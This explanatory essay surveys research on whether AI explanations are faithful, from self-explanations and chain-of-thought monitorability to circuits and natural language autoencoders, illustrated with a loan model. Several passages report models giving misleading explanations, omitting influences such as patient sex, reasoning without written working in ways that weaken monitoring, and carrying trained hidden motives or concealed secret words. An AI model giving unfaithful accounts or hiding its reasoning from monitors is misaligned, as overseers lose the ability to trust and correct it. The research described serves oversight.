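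The study took its similar cases from real data because edited cases can be impossible. For example, an earlier method applied to the same medical records produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each dataset and tested 18 models. Five language models, four of them among the 18, served as predictors.

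Explanations helped on average for every model. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first two rows include the smallest and largest gains among the 18 models. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but Mayne and colleagues found no such trend among the commercial models. All 18 models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the best current models.

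The explanations improve predictions, but many errors remain. Even with GPT-5.2's explanations, the predictors were wrong about 18% of the time. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, whereas the explanations achieved 35.6%.

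The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. Explanations improved the two strongest predictors by about 5 percentage points and the other three by 11 or 12. After normalisation, the gains were about 23% for the strongest two and at least 33% for the others. Without explanations, predictors too often expected the answer to change when it did not, and explanations roughly halved this error for the weaker ones. Part of the benefit therefore came from correcting a weakness in the predictors, and human readers may have different weaknesses.

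The average normalised gain also depended on the subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where every Gemma 3 model's explanations made predictions worse. Among the commercial models, explanations helped more when the model's stated confidence in its answer was high. Claude Opus 4.5's explanations raised prediction accuracy by 16.8 points at high confidence and 2.9 points at low confidence.

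For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations written for the user with the chains of thought. The explanations helped predictors more, even though they were much shorter, averaging 135 words against 722. Young found that the chain of thought was more likely to contain the hint. These findings are compatible, because a long text can include a revealing detail and still be hard to use for prediction.

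### When the stated principle fails

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models they list results for, and was highest in the smallest models. The label is a little harsh, because the count includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong even without the explanation.

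In one of the traffic dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues ahead, it hits a barrier and kills four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue ahead. Claude's explanation cited a principle of not actively harming others, while GPT-5.2's was that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people.

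The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. Both principles still favoured continuing ahead, but both models now chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. With one answer per version, chance could have played some part, but a reader who trusted either explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

In another case, closer to lending, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000 a year, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed her to black and divorced, it predicted that she did not. In its first explanation, the model had discussed the pay gap between men and women but left out race and marital status. Because both changed at once, the case doesn't show which one mattered.

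Across the income dataset, however, changes in education or occupation made highly misleading explanations more likely, while changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures came from the difficulty of describing how relevant facts combine, rather than from hiding bias. The averages support this but can't rule out hidden bias in a particular decision.

### A good prediction doesn't require the right process

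Simulatability can be worked out by hand for the lender's original model. The refused applicant has a high income, high debt and no history with the lender. Three similar applicants each differ in one respect. The model refuses the one with a low income and approves the one with low debt and the one who is a long-standing customer. A reader who expects the same decision every time is right about one of the three. A reader who is told "your debts are too high" will expect only the applicant with low debt to succeed, and is right about two:

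normalised gain = (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1/2

The sentence would get the same score if it came from a clerk who had never seen the model but knew that lenders dislike debt. The full rule, (I and D) or T, would score 1 for both network A and network B, although they reach their decisions differently. Simulatability therefore tests behavioural faithfulness, and an explanation can score perfectly while giving a false account of the process.

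Mayne and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. If models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outsider lacks, their own explanations should work better. They did, in every family:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
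|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage is statistically clear but small. A model with no access to the decision provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. These explanations are apparently predictive mostly because they draw on common knowledge, such as why employees leave.

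Even the small advantage has more than one possible cause. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised her low salary for her age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show a longer tenure and a higher degree, GPT-5.2's prediction changed and Claude's did not, as their explanations would suggest. GPT-5.2 may have detected what caused its first prediction. Or it may associate short tenure with leaving, and this association may have shaped the prediction and the explanation separately. In the second case, GPT-5.2's explanation would still predict its behaviour better than Claude's would, even though GPT-5.2 had no insight into how it reached that decision.

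The other models were also explaining their own answers, not those of the model under study. An outsider who had seen hundreds of GPT-5.2's decisions about employees might predict the next one better than someone relying on GPT-5.2's own explanation. Outperforming an outsider who has seen none of the decisions is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than outperforming one who has seen many. Hint tests help here because a model's general opinions about the subject would not lead it to cite a planted hint as a cause. Many models do poorly on those tests.

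### Reasons for hope and for doubt

On the optimistic reading, self-explanations contain information about behaviour, and developers can improve them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that they tended to write out their use of a cue even when they could have used it silently. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training can make chains of thought more informative about what a model will do. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from one family of models, Olmo 3, became more predictive during the later stages of training, though nobody had trained the models to do this.

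On the pessimistic reading, models write what training encourages, and the text can omit an important influence on their answers. In a difficult medical task studied in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the models needed written reasoning to reach an answer. The patient's sex strongly influenced their diagnoses, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a reason into a model's own reasoning text, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer, and found that the model would not later report its influence. Further training might also remove models' habit of writing out cues, since the study of eleven models found that this was a tendency rather than a necessity.

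These results are more compatible than the two readings suggest. Models often write down the steps of a calculation, and decoding a cue is one such step. A patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without being a step, so the text may have no natural place for it. Bias in lending would probably work this way too. The staff can therefore treat a self-explanation as a useful guess about how the model treats similar applicants, but they should not take the omission of sex or race as evidence that neither played a part.

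Late in 2026, two groups reported that models need to write down less of their reasoning. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AISI's oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve this unwritten reasoning, and they expect chains of thought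 to become less informative as models grow more capable.

A chain of thought can't record steps that the model never wrote down, even if everything in it is accurate. This limit already applies to loan decisions, because weighing a few facts about an applicant takes little written working. If the model rejects an application without writing any reasoning and then cites the applicant's debt, staff can test that explanation by lowering the debt in the application and running it again, several times if the answers vary. They could also look for the cause inside the network, where even unwritten reasoning has to take place.

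## Are explanations drawn from inside the network more reliable?

A network's internal values produce its decisions, but the model's own explanation of a decision may have little to do with how it was made. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies these values, can change one and see whether the output changes too. An explanation built this way doesn't rely on what the model writes about itself. But a large model has too many internal values to list, so researchers must choose which to report and how to describe them, and two careful researchers may choose differently.

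### Finding the parts that matter

A network's activations are the values it computes while processing an input. The basic experiment is activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model. The first run uses the original input, and the second uses an altered input that lacks the information behind the behaviour. The third repeats one of these runs with a single activation copied from the other. If the output changes, that activation matters to the behaviour.

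The lender's staff could try this on the refused applicant, who has a high income, high debt and no history with the lender, using the same applicant with low debt for comparison. Network A has one inner neuron for "high income with low debt", which is off for the real applicant and on for the altered one. If the staff switch it on in the real applicant's run, the final neuron computes 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the network approves the loan. Network B has separate checks for income and debt. Copying the income check changes nothing, because it is on in both runs, but copying the debt check turns the refusal into an approval. Patching can therefore distinguish A from B, although they make the same decision for every applicant.

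The result depends on the comparison customer, much as SHAP scores depend on the baseline. If the staff had chosen a long-standing customer with high debt, A's inner neuron would have been off in both runs and looked irrelevant.

By repeating the experiment across a network, researchers can extract a circuit, a part of the network's internal connections said to produce a given behaviour. A program called ACDC starts with the whole model and tests one connection at a time, replacing its signal with the signal from the altered input. It removes the connection if

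KL(p ‖ q) < τ

Here p is the full model's probabilities for the next token, q is the probabilities after the replacement, and KL measures how far apart they are. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller but less accurate circuit. Faster methods use gradients to estimate each connection's effect and keep the connections with the highest scores.

A circuit shows where a computation happens. Someone still has to work out what its parts compute.

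### Neurons or learned features?

That job is easier if each part has one meaning. For years, most researchers thought neurons were poor units of explanation because one neuron could respond to several unrelated concepts. They turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of activation patterns that each spread over many neurons. These patterns are also called features, but they are learned from the network's activations and are different from input features such as income. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation h as a sum of patterns dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and its training minimises

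‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many patterns at once, so that each activation breaks down into a few of them. People or language models then label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

In late 2026 researchers reopened the question of whether this detour is necessary. Cammarata argued that people can understand most single neurons, and Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still respond to legal language in one text and to recipes in another. This is a small problem when explaining a single decision, because the explainer can see which text the model was given, but it is a larger problem for a global explanation.

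Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model. Learned features come from a second training procedure, and a feature dictionary of a different size may divide the same activations differently. But a decision in a large model can involve too many neurons to list. Neurons seem to me the safer unit for checking an explanation, and learned features may be better for summarising it, though the evidence from late 2026 is too new to settle this.

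### Tracing one answer

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, use learned features to trace how a model reached one answer. Researchers first build a replacement model, in which learned features stand in for blocks of neurons that are hard to interpret. They then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weak links. Extra terms in the graph, which nobody can interpret, make up for the replacement model's errors.

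In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph contained a feature for "ends in 91" that was active before the tool returned a result, and a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The "ends in 91" feature influenced the answer more, which suggests that the model had already solved the problem and relied on its own result.

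Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A graph also describes the replacement model, so it can be wrong about the original even when it describes the replacement correctly. To check for this, researchers change the corresponding activations in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

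### Several perfect explanations of one network

Even an explanation that passes such checks may have rivals that pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals in networks so small that a computer could try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They called a circuit perfect if it had a circuit error of zero:

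circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the network agree ÷ all inputs tested)

The network contained 85 perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the algorithms' steps should. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

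These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and one perfect circuit can be another with unnecessary components added. But some of the competing explanations do describe different algorithms.

The loan model shows how this can happen. Network C contains the inner neurons of both A and B. Its neuron H detects high income with low debt, P is the income check from B, and Q is the debt check from B. Long-standing customers pass both checks, as before. C approves if

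2H + 2T + P + Q > 1.5

C makes the same eight decisions as A and B. If an analyst keeps only H and T, the simplified formula still gives every decision correctly, and C seems to work like A. Keeping only P and Q also gives every decision correctly, but then C seems to work like B. Each circuit leaves out half of what the network does, even though it reproduces all the decisions.

This matters to the engineer who wants a long history to make up for a low income but not for high debt. If she found only the B-like circuit in C and cut the connection between customer history and the debt check, as works in B, nothing would change, because a long history would still lead to approval through its direct connection. She could have discovered the problem by removing the circuit and testing what was left. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest stricter criteria that require a justification for leaving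 components out of an explanation.

The median number of rival circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models learn many different tasks, so they too may have fewer explanations than their size suggests. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

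They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. If an explanation predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control the model, a rival explanation may do no harm. That answer works for the loan applicant, who gets the same counterfactuals from either circuit, but less well for the engineer, whose repair failed.

### Would two analysts report the same thing?

Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, but they can analyse it in many reasonable ways and compare the results. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 analyses of how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The analyses differed in the method of searching for a circuit, the replacement for removed signals, the measure of success, the size threshold and the prompts. Every option came from published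 software.

More than half of the analyses found no circuit that met the threshold rule. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of short statement a company might file with a regulator, for example that the behaviour comes mainly from the early layers and is spread over many components.

Mahale found that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of all the connections found in either. The most common explanation, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that early layers produced the behaviour. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that late layers did.

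To summarise the disagreement, Mahale calculated a flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses produce different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that produced a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. The main result was 73.2%. Mahale repeated the calculation at three levels of granularity, for statements addressed to a person affected by a decision and for those addressed to someone overseeing the system. The last column below is the highest flip rate possible with k statements, 1 − 1/k.

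| Addressed to | Granularity | Different statements | Flip rate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Coarse | 2 | 39.5% | 50.0% |
| Affected person | Medium | 4 | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Affected person | Fine | 8 | 67.4% | 87.5% |
| Overseer | Coarse | 3 | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| Overseer | Medium | 9 | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Overseer | Fine | 12 | 76.8% | 91.7% |

Coarser statements necessarily flipped less often, because each fine statement adds detail to a coarse one. Relative to the highest possible rate, they were hardly more stable. The overseer's coarse statements reached 86% of that rate and the fine ones 84%. Vaguer descriptions of a circuit were therefore less likely to be contradicted mostly because they contained fewer details.

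Agreeing on one part of the method didn't help much either. Fixing the success measure, the choice with the largest effect, still left a flip rate of 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 27.1%. But that average includes very large circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, which all led to the same statement. At each smaller size, the medium-granularity statements flipped in 34% to 58% of pairs.

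Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones flipped in 27.5% of pairs and random ones in 42.3%. The analyses had therefore found something real about the model, though not enough for two analysts to count on agreeing. Across all sizes, random circuits flipped less often than discovered ones (67.7% against 73.2%), but that comparison is misleading because a large random circuit touches every component of the model and so always yields the same statement.

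I have some doubts about how far the headline figure generalises. Circuits with only ten connections make up a third of the analyses that produced a statement, and the least accurate circuits gave the right answer only about half the time. A careful analyst might have rejected many of these. Mahale also relied on the faster, gradient-based methods. On a different task, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that in the larger models one such method recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. Slower methods like ACDC might agree more often. Mahale studied only one task in one small model, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

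### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two circuits can also look different but do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits for rare and common words differed, which might suggest that the models copy the two kinds of word by different mechanisms.

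Further tests gave no reliable evidence that particular connections are special to one frequency range. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in the circuit for only one range and added them to the connections common to all the circuits. The additions improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. Only 1% to 2% of these added connections appeared every time the researchers repeated the extraction. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect the difference.

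Mahale considered whether this could explain the flipping statements and argued that it could not, because the GPT-2 circuits didn't behave alike. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly the rate their overall accuracy would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the circuits were not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms in the model, since a circuit that does the task badly may not represent any mechanism.

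Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, and their circuits overlapped by roughly 37% to 79%. Mahale changed the method. The two studies' results are compatible if one good method tends to find interchangeable versions of a mechanism while a mixture of methods does not. Either way, a single connection in one circuit diagram is weak evidence about the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results.

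They also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including connections the circuit-finding method had rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Circuits with a proof

Most tests of a circuit use a finite sample of inputs, so the circuit may fail on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace sampling with proof. They place the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use verification software to prove that

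‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a chosen region

The region might contain every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph at each pixel. The program removes a component only if it can prove that the remaining circuit still satisfies this condition.

In tests on four small image networks, circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed within the limit throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, while the proven circuits did so in 100%. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. For a network that classifies small photographs, they averaged 19.2 components, compared with 16.5 for the sampled circuits, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. Verification software can't yet handle the largest models.

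The proof shows that a circuit's outputs match the network's, but not that it is the only circuit that does. Both circuits in network C match on all eight applicants, so both would pass. Hadad and colleagues can also search for the smallest circuit that passes, which in C would be the A-like one because it has one inner neuron instead of two. But P and Q still affect the total even though a smaller circuit exists. Méloux and colleagues likewise doubt that a single extra component is a good reason to dismiss a different explanation.

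### Turning activations into sentences

Circuits and graphs take expertise to read. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences, the natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, both adapted from copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure as the fraction of variance explained:

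FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Before the main training, both parts learn from Claude's summaries of the text the model was reading, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

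In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next, the verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text, edited related words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model's next line ended in a rhyme with the new word or a related one. This is good evidence that the text described a plan that affected the output.

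The method has also helped with the harder task of finding a model's hidden motive. Anthropic trained a model to have a motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and had an AI auditor look for it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method and in less than 3% without it. It had no access to the model's training data in either case. The auditor's sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. The gain is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, which is far from reliable.

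### How true are the sentences?

The verbaliser's texts often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the verbaliser's claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was reading. About 64% of claims about the general theme were right, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser got the subject right but cited a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the texts for themes and confirm important findings by other methods.

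These figures cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the input itself. No such record exists for a claim that the model suspects a trick, so the researchers could only test whether such claims became more or less common when they should, for example after making an artificial test look more realistic.

The training doesn't directly reward truth. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose a verbaliser writes "the applicant has a dog" whenever a lender's model represents high debt, and "the applicant has a cat" when it represents low debt. The reconstructor could learn this code and recover the activations perfectly, although no application mentions a pet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the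 texts, reordering them and translating them into French, and the reconstructions were barely less accurate. This suggests that the texts don't rely on codes hidden in their wording, but a code made of false statements would survive the test, because "the applicant has a dog" means the same thing in French.

Independent studies have found this weakness in practice. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. More than 75% of the claims in the resulting explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the input. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders with the same method, false or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate.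 The judge was given only the input, so some of the unsupported claims may correctly describe what the model was predicting would come next.

The same texts were still informative, since a language model that read only the verbaliser's text could pick the real continuation of the input out of ten options at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autoencoders that started from different summaries had similar reconstruction scores but differed greatly in plausibility. One that started from deliberately false summaries ended with a score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one, even though fewer than 1% of its claims were plausible. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that the sentences are true.

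Other tests are more encouraging. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by verbalising the difference between each model's activations and the original model's. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small language model to guess facts about a text, such as the writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read the verbaliser's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. They also reduced false claims substantially by rewarding true ones at the end of training, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

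That result suggests that lenders could use the verbaliser to reveal inferences a model never mentions, such as a guess at an applicant's nationality based on their writing. But a model can make an inference without using it in the decision, so staff would still have to test whether it affected the outcome.

Verbalisers seem to be poor at showing, on their own, whether something caused a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model thirty multiple-choice questions in which a square marked the right answer, then one in which it marked a wrong answer. They used the verbaliser's text to judge whether the square had caused the model's mistake. Improvements to the autoencoder that raised most other scores did not make these judgements more accurate. They cite an earlier study in which autoencoders and several other internal methods were no better than the transcript alone for predicting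 whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what would have happened with a different input. This is plausible because an activation records part of one run, and the effect of a change also depends on how the rest of the network would respond. If an explanation mentioned nationality, the lender's staff would have reason to change the signs of nationality in the application and run the model again.

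## What are the levels of abstraction, and when is a high-level account true of a network?

A circuit diagram, a list of influential inputs and the rule (I and D) or T can all describe the same network. They differ in their level of abstraction, meaning the kind of terms they use to explain a decision. Neuroscientists and philosophers sorted descriptions by level decades before large language models existed, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their schemes.

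### Marr's levels

David Marr studied vision in brains and machines. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, argued that understanding the brain takes four "nearly independent" levels of description: the nature of the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms that carry out the algorithm, and the hardware. His better-known later version has three levels, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate with a supermarket cash register:

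- **Computational:** what the system does. The cash register adds.
- **Algorithmic:** how it represents the information, and the steps it takes. It might use decimal digits, add the ones first and carry.
- **Implementation:** which physical parts do the work. They could be gears or silicon.

At the computational level, the lender's model sorts applicants into those to approve and those to refuse. The formulas `(I and D) or T` and `(I or T) and (D or T)` are two algorithms for the same sorting. The implementation level consists of the parts that carry out the algorithm, and two networks with very different weights could implement the same algorithm.

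Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses Marr's levels to work out who needs which explanation. On this view, opacity is relative to a person, and a system is opaque only to someone who lacks the knowledge their role requires. Zednik's main example is also a loan model, and the last column of the table below applies the levels to the refused applicant with a high income, high debt and no history with the lender.

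| Question | Marr's level | Who mostly asks it | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | The clerk who enters the data | It returns "refuse" for these three inputs |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | The employee who makes the final decision, the auditor, the applicant, people whose records trained the model | In past records, newcomers with high debt often failed to repay |
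| How does it do it? | Algorithmic | The engineer | It tests for high income with low debt, then for customer history |
| Where does it happen? | Implementation | The engineer, sometimes the auditor | On a particular chip in a particular country |

To answer a why-question in Zednik's sense, someone has to look outside the system, at the pattern in the world that it tracks. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. The photographs of friendly tanks all showed sunny weather, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Because its answers were right, an account of what it did would have revealed no fault.

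The match between people and questions is looser than it appears in the table. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know that low debt would have changed the decision. That fact is about what the model does, and it would be just as useful to the applicant if debt were unrelated to repayment.

Researchers also disagree about which level neurons belong to. He et al. treat "these neurons encode whether the subject is plural" as a claim about implementation. Zednik's where-questions concern hardware, whereas finding out what a neuron detects mainly answers a how-question. Marr's older, four-level version avoids the confusion because it separates mechanisms from hardware. In a trained network, the neurons are the mechanism, and the same neurons can run on many different chips.

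### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted explanations by the strategy people use to predict what a system will do. He called these strategies stances, and *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (McCarthy, 1990) summarises them. From the physical stance, one works out how the parts will interact. From the design stance, one relies on what the system is designed to do, like a traveller who sets a motel alarm clock without wondering what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as having beliefs and goals.

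Someone taking the physical stance towards the lender's model would follow electrical signals through a chip. That is impractically slow, but it may be the only way to predict what a damaged chip will do. Someone taking the design stance would expect the model to favour low debt, because the lender built it to pick out people who will repay. Someone taking the intentional stance would treat the model as wanting to avoid defaults and believing this applicant is a risk, and so would expect evidence that the debt is gone to change its mind.

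Both schemes run from purposes down to physics, but they have different standards of success. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally, whether or not it really has beliefs. Networks A and B make the same decisions, so the story about wanting to avoid defaults is equally good for both. By contrast, an account at Marr's algorithmic level can predict every decision and still be false. For example, (I and D) or T predicts all of network B's decisions, but it isn't the procedure B uses.

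The design stance also fits trained networks awkwardly. The lender decided the model's overall purpose, but nobody designed its inner neurons, so they have no intended functions to look up.

### More detail is not always a lower level

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, to show that people describe computations in more or less detail. Adam is a version of this method with a particular schedule for adjusting the weights, and a program that runs Adam must also fix the size of each step. In Marr's scheme, all three descriptions are algorithms because they are procedures for adjusting weights, and they differ only in their level of detail.

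The same holds for loans. "The applicant owes £18,000" is more precise than "the applicant has high debt", but both are about the applicant. "The inner neuron stayed off" is at a different level because it is about the network. Anyone who knows the lender's threshold for high debt can tell whether £18,000 exceeds it. But to conclude from the neuron staying off that "this applicant lacks the ability to repay", we need evidence that the neuron stands for ability to repay.

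Mahale's coarse, medium and fine statements about GPT-2 all summarized circuits, so they varied in granularity within one level of abstraction. Their instability therefore doesn't show that an account at another level would be equally unstable.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

To show that a network follows an algorithm, researchers have to connect the two levels, for instance by looking for the algorithm's intermediate results inside the network. Zednik describes a study of networks that evaluate expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). One strategy works out each bracket as it closes, and another keeps a running total, flipping signs where needed. Both give −1 as the answer, but just after the 3, the bracket strategy should have stored −1 and the running-total strategy 6. The researchers trained a second network to read stored values from the first one's activations, and the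 readings fitted the running-total strategy better.

That is only evidence that the information is present, since a network can store a value and never use it. Causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and others developed for neural networks, therefore adds an intervention. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network. She then uses activation patching to copy that part's value from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and the algorithm predicts what the output should be:

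N(b, with the part's value from s) = g(b, v(s)) for every base b and source s

Here N is the network's output, v(s) is the value the algorithm's variable takes on the source input, and g is the algorithm's output on the base input with that variable set to v(s).

This test can distinguish between the two loan algorithms. The base is the refused applicant, and the source is a newcomer with a low income and low debt, whom the model also refuses.

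The algorithm (I or T) and (D or T) has an income check and a debt check. The base applicant passes the income check and fails the debt check, while the source applicant does the reverse. If we copy the source's debt check result into the base applicant's run, both checks pass, so this algorithm predicts approval. The algorithm (I and D) or T has one intermediate value, "high income with low debt", which is false for both applicants. Copying it changes nothing, so this algorithm predicts refusal.

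In network B, the debt-check neuron is off for the base applicant and on for the source. With the source's value copied into the base run, both inner neurons are on and B approves, although it refuses both applicants without the swap. In network A, the inner neuron is off for both applicants, so A still refuses after the copy.

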